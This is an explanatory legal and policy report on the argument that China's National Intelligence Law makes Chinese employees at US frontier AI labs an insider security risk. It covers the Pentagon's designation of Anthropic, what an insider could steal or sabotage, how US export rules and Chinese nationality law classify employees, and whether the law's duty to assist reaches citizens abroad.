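# Foreign Employees at AI Companies and the Security Argument from China's National Intelligence Law

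## The argument and the people it concerns

In March 2026 the Pentagon told a federal court that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, posed a greater security risk because its Chinese employees might comply with China's National Intelligence Law. Article 7 of the 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work.

The claim came up in a lawsuit that Anthropic filed after Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated it a supply chain risk. Hegseth was responding to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The designation is a finding that a supplier could be a route for an adversary's sabotage or subversion, and it allows the Pentagon to exclude that supplier from sensitive systems. The point about employees also applies to the other frontier labs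 (the companies that train the most capable AI models), since they all recruit many researchers from abroad.

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence agencies.
2. That duty, or the pressure behind it, reaches citizens who work abroad.
3. Some of those citizens work at American AI companies and can reach valuable assets there.
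4. The companies' ordinary safeguards would not stop them from taking or damaging those assets.
5. So employing them raises the risk.

The "or" in the second premise matters because legal duty and pressure expose different people. If the risk comes from the legal duty, it depends on citizenship, and someone who has given up Chinese citizenship is beyond the law's reach. If it comes from pressure, such as a visit to someone's parents, citizenship matters much less, and an American with family in Chengdu may be more exposed than a Chinese citizen with no one left in China. People can easily cite the law as evidence when the risk they describe is pressure.

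The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because anyone with access to secrets, including Americans, raises the risk of losing them. Supporting a policy requires evidence that Chinese employees raise that risk significantly more than the people who would otherwise hold the same jobs.

### What an insider could take or damage

Security specialists call this an insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access uses it to steal, leak or sabotage. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be interested in frontier model companies. Stolen research is valuable because it lets a rival close a technological gap without the cost and time of doing the work, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Mahmood (2026),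 who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, told another House committee that China is short of capital, talent and semiconductors, and must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. Mahmood was arguing for a harder line, but the list of shortages helps identify what would be worth stealing.

The first concern is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without spending the money, researchers' time and chips needed to train it, and could try to remove the developer's safeguards. A thief would still need chips to run the model, so stolen weights would relieve only part of the semiconductor shortage.

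Weights also become outdated when the next model comes out. Training methods, such as source code, recipes for preparing data, and knowledge of which expensive experiments failed, stay useful longer because a rival's own engineers could use them to build successors. They are also hard to guard, since people can carry much of what matters in their heads. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls. Its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which cover technology in general, state that no way of disclosing sensitive know-how is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory.

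Some copying requires no insider. In distillation, the best-known method, developers send huge numbers of queries to an American model and train their own model on the answers, as the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* describes. Anyone who can query a model can attempt this. An insider also has access to things that no customer can reach.

An unreleased model is typically more capable and less constrained than the public version, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), and an employee who tests it for dangerous biological or cyber abilities may see controlled information in its answers. The employee could pass on something valuable without copying any model weights. A rival state would also learn, months early, what American models will soon be able to do.

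An employee could also pass on a company's plans, such as release dates, chip purchases and work for the government. This is old-fashioned espionage, and it needs no technical access. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, had planted a listening device in a conference room.

The harms discussed so far all involve theft, but the designation concerns damage to systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. An employee who took Claude's weights to Beijing would seriously harm the United States without interfering with any Pentagon system.

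An employee who poisoned a new model before delivery would fit the definition. Other ways of sabotaging a model seem to be ruled out, because the court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that a deployed model does not change on its own. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new model before they approve it, so a saboteur would have to plant a flaw that their tests missed. That may be possible, since the court remarked that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected.

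Few employees could do the most serious harm. Just Security distinguishes three groups: the many staff who need only a basic check, those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related evaluations, and the handful who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. The third premise is therefore true of only a minority of employees at every frontier lab.

### Four employees, and how the law classes them

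Chinese law applies to people based on their citizenship, while American export rules depend mostly on immigration status, so the same person can be classified differently under each.

The American rules apply to a "foreign person", a narrower term than "foreign national". A foreign national is anyone who is not a citizen of the country where they work. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a green-card holder (lawful permanent resident), or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) set out whom the rule covers.

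**A Chinese citizen on a work visa** is subject to Article 7 as a citizen and to the export rules as a foreign person. Showing this person controlled technology counts as exporting it to China, so the employer needs a licence if shipping the same technology there would require one. The export rules do not stop the company from hiring them.

A Chinese citizen with a green card is still a Chinese citizen. Under Article 9 of the National People's Congress' *Nationality Law of the People's Republic of China* (1980), a national who has settled abroad loses Chinese nationality on acquiring a foreign one. A green card grants residence, not nationality, so an engineer who receives one has the same passport and the same duty under Chinese law as before, as well as the same parents. It does change the employer's obligations under US export rules. An employer that holds a deemed export licence for someone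 must report on that person's status every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security ends the reporting once the person gets a green card, because the employer no longer needs a licence.

This person could give up Chinese citizenship without becoming American, but only with approval from China's Ministry of Public Security. Article 10 of China's Nationality Law allows people who have settled abroad to apply, and Article 12 bars state functionaries and serving soldiers from renouncing their citizenship.

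A green card does not prove loyalty either. In 2025 the Justice Department charged a Chinese national in Oregon who was a lawful permanent resident with acting as an unregistered agent of the Chinese government and carrying out clandestine intelligence tasks. The deemed export rules would not restrict what such a person could see at a frontier lab.

**A naturalised American born in China** is formally outside both systems. China does not recognise dual nationality (Article 3), and Article 9 removes Chinese nationality automatically. But Sinoblawg's *Nationality Conflict and Dual Nationality in China*, a lawyer's commentary, notes problems in applying Article 9. The law's text suggests one reason. People who renounce their nationality must apply, and they receive a certificate. Article 14 exempts those who lose it automatically from applying, so they may have no Chinese document proving the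 loss. It is unclear whether a Chinese security officer would care about the document, and that question leads back to the "or" in the second premise.

**A Saudi citizen with a green card** has no obligation to China under any reading of Article 7, and is not a foreign person under the export rules either. This report includes the example because of the OpenAI arrest. Prosecutors say the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). They also say a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that the engineer's wife and infant son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If these allegations are true, one of the most serious known insider cases at a frontier lab had nothing to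 do with Chinese law.

| Employee | Foreign national in the US? | Chinese citizen under Chinese law? | Foreign person under US export rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen, work visa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen, green card | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naturalised American, born in China | No | No, if Article 9 works as written | No |
| Saudi citizen, green card | Yes | No | No |

Three of these four are foreign nationals, two are Chinese citizens and one is a foreign person. If all four were born abroad, a count of "foreign-born staff" would include them all.

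The categories diverge further in less typical cases. Suppose a Chinese citizen becomes a Canadian citizen and then takes a job in California on a work visa. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats this person as Canadian because it goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the separate rules on arms exports, known as ITAR, count every country where a person has ever held citizenship, so a release to the same person is also an export to China under those rules. Or suppose a Chinese citizen holds permanent residence in Britain and keeps it after moving to the United States. Under the bureau's general policy, a release to them counts as an export to Britain, though they remain a Chinese citizen under Chinese law.

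Being born in the United States does not always rule out Chinese nationality. Under Article 5 of China's Nationality Law, a child born abroad to Chinese parents is Chinese unless a parent has settled abroad and the child acquired foreign nationality at birth. An engineer born in Ohio while both parents were students there might therefore count as a Chinese national. The answer depends on the meaning of "settled", which the law does not define.

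Much of the public debate conflates these groups, and inconsistent official terms add to the confusion. The bureau's older FAQs use "foreign national" where its 2024 guidelines use "foreign person". The most quoted figures on AI talent sort researchers by birthplace or by where they earned a degree, neither of which shows their current citizenship.

The confusion can have practical effects. On June 12, 2026, the bureau told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic cut off access for its own foreign-person employees until the government lifted the controls on June 30, as Just Security recounts. By its terms, such a restriction excludes a German on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card, so it would make little sense as a response to the National Intelligence Law.

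### Three claims that need different evidence

"Chinese employees are a risk because of Chinese law" can mean at least three things: that a legal duty exists, that a particular person is likely to act on it, or that the company employing that person is unsafe. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two without contradiction.

Whether a duty exists depends on the law's text and how Chinese authorities read it. If it does, it binds every Chinese citizen equally, so it cannot help distinguish the rare citizen who would spy from the many who would not. That requires knowing what Chinese agencies ask for in practice, whom they ask, what they can threaten or offer, and how people respond. American regulators have taken a mixed view of whether nationality alone should decide access. Under one provision of ITAR, nationality alone does not bar access to defence technology, and employers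 can screen staff for "substantive contacts" such as regular travel or continuing business ties. Yet ITAR also has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, as Just Security notes, whatever their contacts.

The claim about the company needs different evidence, including who has access to what, how well the company vets people (checks their background, ties and conduct), and how it compares with other suppliers. The government's own record on Anthropic is mixed. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting the company and then cleared it to support Top Secret work. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation unlawful, finding that the only factor unique to Anthropic on which the government still relied was "trust", by which it meant the company's public criticism and hard bargaining.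 Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that in September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the supply chain risk label in a related case, with one judge dissenting.

The argument about employees has one advantage over the argument about trust, which is that it fits the Pentagon's 2012 instructions on supply chain risk. Those instructions describe sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", which covers a Chinese agency working through an employee but not an American company with strong views about its contract. But the agency could also work through an employee of any other lab. OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Pentagon just as the department was breaking with Anthropic, recruits from the same pool. Unless Anthropic's staff or safeguards differ from OpenAI's in some way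 that matters, the National Intelligence Law cannot explain why the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

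## What the National Intelligence Law says

The National Intelligence Law has 32 articles, most of which cover what China's intelligence agencies may do and how the state should support them. The American argument rests on one sentence of Article 7, which sets out a general duty to assist intelligence work, and, less often, on Article 14, which lets the agencies turn that duty into a specific request. Neither article contains a penalty, so finding out what happens to a person who refuses means reading both alongside the penalty articles and several other security laws.

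### How the law came about

Chinese citizens had a legal duty to help the security services long before 2017. Article 16 of the 1993 State Security Law required citizens and organisations to provide "convenience or other assistance" for state security work. Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document library, carries the law in English.

In November 2014 the legislature repealed that law and replaced it with a Counterespionage Law. A new National Security Law with a far wider scope followed in July 2015. A Chinese introduction to the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家安全法* (2015) lists eleven fields of security, including culture and technology. By the end of 2016 China also had new laws on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and foreign NGOs.

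The intelligence law came next. The State Council, China's cabinet, submitted a draft to the congress's Standing Committee, and Chen Wenqing, then Minister of State Security, presented it. NPC Observer's *25th Session Watch Pt. 2*, a blog post on that session, noted that state media had reported nothing about the draft's content or the discussion, which was unusual even for a security bill. In March 2017 the committee's chairman, Zhang Dejiang, announced that the law was coming and called for faster work on security legislation, according to USITO's *National Intelligence Law In The Works For 2017* (2017).

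The committee published a draft on 16 May and took comments until 4 June (Jones Day, *A New Chinese National Intelligence Law Is on Its Way*, 2017). It passed the law on 27 June, and the law took effect the next day. *China passes new intelligence law to 'ensure nation's security interests are met'* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2017) called the round of discussions before the law passed unusually brief.

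Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, compared the May draft with the final June version and concluded that the drafters had to soften some of the demands. Article 6 of the draft required help from state organs, armed forces, political parties, social groups, enterprises, public institutions and citizens. Article 7 of the final version lists only organisations and citizens.

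Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, by contrast interprets the same edit as a deliberate choice to cover every type of organisation. This reading fits the words better, since a company is an organisation whether or not the law lists companies, and even Tanner doubted that foreign businesses would gain much from the change. The dispute hardly matters for individual employees, because both versions mention citizens. The final law also kept the draft's maximum of 15 days' detention for obstruction and for leaks, which Amnesty International's *China Submission to the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission* (2017) had criticised.

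The April 2018 amendment, part of a package that revised six laws, was minor. Its only visible effect was to add the veterans' affairs and medical insurance departments to the bodies that help resettle people who have worked for the agencies. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a Japanese translation that the trade organisation updated in the month the Pentagon made its argument, still lists the 2018 version as the latest.

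### What the articles require

English versions of the law differ in important places, so it helps to check them against the official Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017). For example, a machine translation of the congress's web page, the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), omits the words "after approval" from Article 16, which makes the agencies' powers look less conditional than they are.

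Under Article 5, the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence can all use the law, so a request for help need not come from the Ministry of State Security.

**Article 7** requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. The state protects those who help. The article sets out no trigger or procedure, so the duty exists without anyone invoking it, but citizens cannot tell from it what, if anything, they should be doing.

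Under **Article 14**, agencies lawfully carrying out intelligence work may ask the relevant state bodies, organisations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. Translations of the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, vary in strength. Tanner uses "demand", China Justice Observer (2020), a legal information site, uses "require", and *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* (Government of Canada), published by Canada's intelligence service, uses "request". The verb can mean all three. Article 18 uses a more deferential verb when the agencies seek help from customs, which suggests that Article 14 means something firmer than a polite inquiry.

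Article 14 doesn't require agencies to have a written order, a senior official's approval or an identity card when they ask a citizen for help. The law requires more paperwork when they enter a restricted building.

**Article 16** lets officers on a lawful task, with approval and identification, enter restricted places, question organisations and individuals, and examine or take files and other items. **Article 17** lets officers with identification pass more easily on urgent tasks. It also lets them take priority in using vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, or lawfully requisition them, provided they return the property, pay for its use and compensate any loss. Both articles refer to "individuals", whereas Articles 7 and 14 refer to "citizens", so a foreigner in China can face questioning or requisition too. Under **Article 18**, the agencies may ask customs and border inspectors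 to let people or goods through without inspection.

Two articles describe the agencies' own work. **Article 10** authorises them to use "necessary" means inside and outside China. This covers where the agencies may operate, not whether citizens living abroad must help them. **Article 11** tells them to collect intelligence on harmful acts that foreigners commit, sponsor or carry out together with people in China. The Government of Canada paper says this could cover only terrorists, spies and dissidents, but that a broader reading is more likely because rules issued in December 2017 under the Counterespionage Law treat "fabricating or distorting facts" in ways that endanger state security as an espionage-related offence.

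Neither article mentions foreign technology. An officer who wanted an AI lab's training methods would have to rely on the law's general purposes in Article 2, which include sustainable economic and social development as well as sovereignty and the survival of the regime. The Government of Canada paper takes the economic language as a sign that the agencies will continue economic espionage. That is an inference from a broad phrase, though the phrase seems to cover almost any valuable technology.

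The law also sets limits on the agencies. Article 8 requires them to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, but the ban on leaking does not stop them from collecting a company's secrets. Officials who break these rules face discipline or prosecution under Article 31.

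Article 12 lets the intelligence agencies form "cooperative relationships" with individuals and give them work, which roughly describes recruiting agents. On paper, the law offers substantial benefits to people who help. Article 9 provides rewards for major contributions. Articles 23 to 25 provide protection or rescue if an agent or their close relatives are in danger, resettlement for those who need it, and compensation for injury, death or lost property.

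Those promises might interest an engineer who was thinking of selling secrets more than Article 7 would. But according to the Government of Canada paper, there was no known public case in which a Chinese service had helped an agent evade prosecution, and officers usually left agents to fend for themselves. The paper describes the new articles as a possible attempt to repair that reputation.

### Whether refusing is an offence

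Suppose a Chinese engineer at a frontier lab flies home for the New Year, and an officer asks how the lab prepares its training data. The engineer declines and flies back to California. If the request was lawful, the engineer has not done what Article 7 requires. It is much less clear whether there is any penalty for refusing.

Article 28 punishes anyone who obstructs the intelligence agencies in their lawful work. The agency can recommend that the person's employer discipline them, or the state security organs or police can warn them or detain them for up to 15 days. If the conduct amounts to a crime, they are prosecuted. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work, and Article 30 punishes impersonating an intelligence officer to commit fraud or extortion. No article punishes a mere failure to support, assist or cooperate.

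China's legislators explicitly banned and punished refusal in earlier laws. Under Article 18 of the 1993 law, citizens asked by investigators about threats to state security "may not refuse" to answer. Article 26 allowed up to 15 days' detention for a person who knew about someone else's spying and withheld it from investigators, and Article 27 made obstruction a separate offence. In China Justice Observer's translation, the 2014 Counterespionage Law kept the words "may not refuse" for requests for evidence of espionage. The 2017 law has no such phrase, and a lawyer for the engineer would probably raise that omission first.

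The opposing argument is that obstruction may include simply refusing to help, because under the 1993 law a person could obstruct the security organs without violence or threats. Tanner points out that the 2017 law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to assist, and that nothing in it explicitly allows anyone to decline. Chinese criminal procedure gives suspects and witnesses no right to silence, and Tanner thought it unclear whether intelligence officers could now require people to answer their questions too.

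The best textual case for punishing refusal comes from a different statute, the 2015 National Security Law. Article 77, as translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), requires citizens to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and military bodies. Article 13 makes anyone who fails to carry out national security duties legally liable, and inaction alone seems to be enough. But Article 13 sets no penalty of its own; it provides for liability "according to the law", so the penalty has to come from another statute.

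| Law | What citizens must do | What the text attaches to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| State Security Law, 1993 (repealed 2014) | Assist state security work and answer investigators | Up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution, for withholding information about a known spy |
| Counterespionage Law, 2014 | Report espionage and give investigators evidence | People "may not refuse" to give evidence |
| National Security Law, 2015 | Give security, police and military bodies necessary support | Liability "according to the law", with no penalty stated |
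| National Intelligence Law, 2017 | Support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work | Nothing for refusal as such; up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution, for obstruction |

The 2017 law does not explicitly make refusal alone an offence, but it leaves officials plenty of room to treat refusal as obstruction. Some lawyers in China think the lack of an explicit offence offers little protection. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told the Financial Times that Huawei "cannot refuse" because companies have an obligation to cooperate. Wang was discussing a company, though, in a passage about data stored in China, which is an easier case for the authorities than knowledge held by an engineer who lives in California.

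Carlsson thinks the law's wording hardly matters. People find it hard to resist the Chinese authorities because the party-state has so much more power than they do, with or without a statute. The size of the penalty supports this view, since fifteen days in detention is a small threat compared with losing a career and possibly going to prison in the United States. Unless officials bring a criminal charge, an engineer who gives in is probably afraid of something other than Article 28.

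The secrecy rule may matter more in practice than the duty to help. An engineer who refuses a request and keeps quiet can reasonably argue that they obstructed nothing. Companies need employees to report such approaches, but an engineer who goes back to California and tells their employer's security team may well have broken Article 7's duty of secrecy. If the approach counts as a state secret, Article 29 sets an explicit penalty for disclosing it.

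### What "in accordance with law" limits

People who think the West exaggerates the law often point to the two-character phrase *yifa*, "in accordance with law". It qualifies the citizen's duty in Article 7 and the agencies' work in Articles 14 and 28. Read strictly, it limits the law, because an agency acting outside its powers cannot make a valid request under Article 14, and a citizen who refuses such a request has not obstructed *lawful* intelligence work.

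It is hard to tell what would be unlawful, because the law never defines "intelligence" or "intelligence work". Tanner contrasts this with Executive Order 12333, the main American directive on intelligence collection, which sets out definitions, procedures and prohibitions in detail. Amnesty International argued that the draft could conceivably cover anything the agencies were interested in. If the purpose is that broad, few requests will fall outside it.

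Several articles, including those on recruiting helpers, surveillance, entry and requisition, also make the agencies' powers depend on "relevant state provisions". These provisions could be strict, but Tanner warned that officials might keep the implementing rules secret or circulate them only internally, in which case citizens couldn't hold officers to them.

Even a citizen who is sure that a request is unlawful has no obvious place to report it. Article 27 gives everyone the right to report or accuse agencies that exceed their powers, forbids retaliation, and requires whichever body receives the complaint to investigate promptly and report the result, but it doesn't name that body. According to Amnesty International's summary, the draft law mentioned "higher-level organs or related departments", and Amnesty found even that too vague. Tanner suspected that companies might only be able to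 complain to the agencies themselves.

The law provides no way to suspend a request while someone reviews it, and no public court procedure for contesting one is known. American companies have gone to federal court to challenge national security letters, which are demands for information that come with a gag order. Under the 1993 law, people who had been detained had 15 days to ask a higher authority to reconsider, and could then sue. The 2017 law has no equivalent. General administrative law may still let someone challenge a detention, but only after they have refused a request and been detained for it.

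The phrase would therefore help a citizen whose case went to an independent judge who could see the rules and decide the case before any punishment, but it offers much less to someone facing an officer who decides what the law permits. Amnesty International had also asked for case-by-case approval by an independent court before the agencies used their intrusive powers, but the final text doesn't provide for it. The law mentions "strict approval procedures" only in Article 15, which covers technical surveillance and the protection of officers' identities, without specifying who gives the approval.

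### Whether the law created a new duty

Tanner, a specialist in Chinese policing and security law, gave the most influential account of what was new in the law. He did not consider the powers to enter buildings, question people and requisition equipment new, because the Counterespionage Law already had most of them. He worried about the purpose of the help people would have to give, and argued that the drafters were trying to shift people's legal obligations from "defense" to "offense".

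Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2014) requires citizens to safeguard the country's security, honour and interests, and requires organisations to prevent and stop espionage. These duties protect China from foreign spies. The 2017 law requires citizens to support intelligence work in general, which includes gathering other countries' secrets. If Tanner is right, this is the change that matters for an AI lab, because an engineer there would be helping to steal secrets rather than to stop foreign spies.

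Others think the law mostly formalised what the agencies were already doing. The Government of Canada paper says the law "codifies existing practice" and finds little new in it about operations, since Chinese services had long compelled citizens to cooperate, commandeered transport and obtained exemptions from customs checks. The changes it identifies are mainly organisational, such as central bodies to set intelligence policy and coordinate the agencies. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017), a briefing by the consultancy Oxford Analytica, called the law partly a "catch-up move" that consolidated practices and structures other countries had built decades earlier. Carlsson concludes that the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens.

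The older statutes support this view more than Tanner's essay suggests. The 1993 law already had the entry power, the priority use of vehicles and buildings, the customs exemptions, the duty to assist and the 15 days' detention, often in nearly the same words. Tanner could fairly reply that the 1993 law was mainly about counterespionage, so the help it demanded was defensive. But Article 77 of the 2015 law requires support for the security organs, the police and the military without limiting it to catching spies, and Article 52 gives those bodies the job of collecting national security intelligence. So the 2015 text could already support a demand for offensive help, though the 2017 law made that demand much more obvious.

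Both sides can be right, because Tanner was describing a change in the text and his critics were mostly describing practice. The law is very good evidence of what the Chinese state believes it may ask of its citizens, because the legislature put it in writing and published it. But it is weak evidence that employing Chinese citizens became riskier in June 2017, since the agencies were already making such requests.

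In 2023 the legislature also widened the Counterespionage Law, which had defined espionage as seeking state secrets and intelligence. The revised definition also covers anything else that bears on national security interests, including ordinary documents and data, according to NCSC (2023), the American government's counterintelligence centre. The revision did not define those interests. The centre also warned that China's newer security laws may compel Chinese citizens who work for American firms *in China* to assist intelligence efforts.

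For an engineer at a lab in California, the revision matters mainly on visits home. It gives officials a wider range of accusations to threaten a visitor with, even one who has only carried a work laptop or talked about work with old classmates. An officer seeking cooperation might find that more useful than Article 7.

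## Whether the duty reaches employees outside China

Article 7 requires citizens to support intelligence work without mentioning where they live, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty applies abroad. Under either reading, an engineer who flies home to China for the New Year is within reach of Chinese officials. The dispute is about the engineer's duty while in California, where an officer can do little more than send a message.

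### The case that the law binds citizens everywhere

The Canadian MP Rick Perkins said in a parliamentary committee that the law compels "all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad" to collaborate with the state's agents on request, according to openparliament.ca. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, calls taking part in intelligence work an obligation "regardless of geographic boundaries". *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, extends the obligation to "all Chinese everywhere".

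The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling supplied the reasoning behind this view in *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019). The firm first noted that the National Intelligence Law has no geographical limit. China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in the same month, applies to networks "within the territory" of China, so the legislature knew how to write such a limit. The National Intelligence Law also applies to any "citizen". Under Article 33 of China's constitution, everyone with Chinese nationality is a citizen, and people don't lose their nationality by moving abroad. Finally, customary international law lets a state regulate what its nationals do abroad. The firm concluded that Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies outside China would "technically" be subject to the law.

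By the same reasoning, the law doesn't bind an American lab with no Chinese parent, such as Anthropic, because it isn't a Chinese organisation. The law would bind any subsidiary the lab set up in China, and it does bind some of Anthropic's employees.

Mannheimer Swartling worked from an English translation, said it was not interpreting the law as Chinese domestic law, and wrote only that the law "could be construed" to cover citizens abroad. Later writers were less cautious. Carlsson's Swedish brief cites the firm but states flatly that the law covers citizens abroad. The FCC, the American telecoms regulator, quoted the firm's phrase "unusually broad scope" in an order against Huawei, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020). Some of the most confident statements about the law's reach therefore rely on one tentative reading of a translation.

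### Huawei's legal opinion and the replies

The best-known argument for a narrower reading comes from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment with a great deal to lose. In May 2018 it gave the FCC an opinion it had commissioned from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. Yang (2019) set out the opinion's main claims alongside replies from other lawyers in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers officials to demand a backdoor (a hidden way into a network), that agencies cannot make companies act against their legitimate interests, and that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China "are not subject to the territorial jurisdiction" of the intelligence law.

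That last claim is only about territorial jurisdiction, which depends on where a person is. Jurisdiction by nationality depends on citizenship. An engineer in Stockholm is outside China's territorial jurisdiction almost by definition. If the engineer is Swedish, the duty probably doesn't apply, and Mannheimer Swartling would agree. If the engineer is Chinese, the claim leaves open whether the law still applies because of their nationality.

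Chinese officials have also been vague on this point. Yang reported that Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work but that China asks companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. Zhang gave no such assurance about citizens. According to Global Times (2019), a Chinese state newspaper, a foreign ministry spokesman said the law obliges intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. This restates Article 8 and doesn't address whether the duty applies abroad.

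Critics first attacked the opinion's independence. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, a commentary from a Czech-based China research project, pointed out that one of the opinion's authors was a Communist Party member. It added that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment, prison and torture. That risk is a stronger reason for doubt than one author's party membership. Huawei also promoted a review by Clifford Chance, a London firm, which called the analysis sound but said that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law and that nobody should treat its review as a legal opinion on that law.

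Pieke (2019), in evidence to the German parliament, noted that the analysis by Huawei's experts had left out the State Security Law, the core of the framework. He presumably meant the 2015 National Security Law, since the legislature had repealed the older State Security Law in 2014. The omission matters because Article 77 of the 2015 law also imposes a duty to support the security agencies.

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote the most detailed critique of the opinion by Huawei's lawyers. *Huawei* (2019), a blog post, reproduces part of the argument. Clarke objected that the opinion did not address demands from provincial and local governments, and that officials have many ways to press a company or a person besides prosecution. Clarke's main complaint was that the lawyers assumed Chinese judges are independent. The courts belong to the state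 and answer to the party, Clarke told Reynolds in *US Legal Expert*.

Huawei then commissioned a rebuttal, which called Clarke's interpretation "misguided, and unsupported by evidence". The rebuttal cited the Administrative Procedure Law, under which companies can sue the government, and a public court directory listing millions of cases in which firms had sought relief from official acts. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, also largely supported Huawei's position. The court directory is weak support for that position, however, because a company that can contest a fine or a refused permit may still have no way to contest a secret request from an intelligence agency. A partner at a Chinese law firm, speaking anonymously to Yang, said that no such case existed and that China "does not have such a litigation path".

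The FCC rejected the narrow reading. It reasoned that the text is vague where a limited law would be specific, and that Huawei's interpretation could not bind the Chinese government. It also noted that Huawei's own expert on Chinese law had admitted to not considering political realities.

Most of this argument was about Huawei, which has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Clarke called ownership an "umbilical cord" because Beijing can instruct the Chinese parent, which can then instruct its subsidiary abroad. The FCC also relied on Huawei's subsidies and its links to the Chinese military. None of these ties exists for an engineer at an American lab, which has no Chinese owner to pass down an order. Only one of the replies to Zhong Lun applies to that engineer, Clarke's point about pressure outside the courts.

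### What the wording supports

What the legislature left out can support either a broad or a narrow reading of the duty. It sometimes limits a law to China's territory, as in the Cybersecurity Law, and sometimes expressly extends one abroad. The clearest recent example of an extension is the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect in July 2026. Its Article 63 provides for legal responsibility for organisations and individuals outside China who "undermine ethnic unity", in the translation used in *China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress and Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Cheng, 2026). A defender of the narrow reading could argue that legislators would have included similar wording in the National Intelligence Law if they had wanted the duty to apply to citizens abroad.

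One answer is that Article 63 is aimed at foreigners, over whom China's claim to jurisdiction is weak and needs to be spelled out. On this view, the word "citizens" is enough to imply that a duty applies to them abroad. But the Criminal Law explicitly mentions crimes that citizens commit abroad, so Chinese drafters don't always leave a law's reach over citizens abroad to implication.

Mannheimer Swartling's other comparison is weaker. The firm noted that the 2015 National Security Law refers to "Citizens of the People's Republic of China", while Article 7 refers to "all" citizens. But the longer phrase has no geographical limit either, and Article 7 is generally understood to bind only Chinese citizens.

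The wide reading has its best textual support in Articles 14 and 10 taken together. Article 14 lets agencies ask citizens for help with lawful intelligence work, and Article 10, which Perkins quoted, authorizes the agencies to work abroad. An officer on a task in California could therefore claim to be making a proper request under Chinese law. The narrow reading requires a reason why Article 14 stops at the border when the work it supports does not, and there is none in the text.

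So the wide reading is better, at least on whether a duty exists. But a citizen abroad may not face a definite legal penalty. The intelligence law sets no penalty for refusal as such. Clarke explains in a blog post that even the ethnic unity law, which does threaten legal responsibility, may create no new liability.

The most obvious source of a penalty for refusing is China's Criminal Law, which makes it a crime to obstruct state security work without violence or threats if the obstruction has serious consequences. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. When ordinary citizens commit crimes abroad, the authorities may decline to prosecute if the maximum sentence is three years or less. To charge an engineer for a refusal made in San Francisco, a prosecutor would have to treat the refusal as obstruction, show that it had serious consequences, and choose to pursue a case that the law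 allows them to drop.

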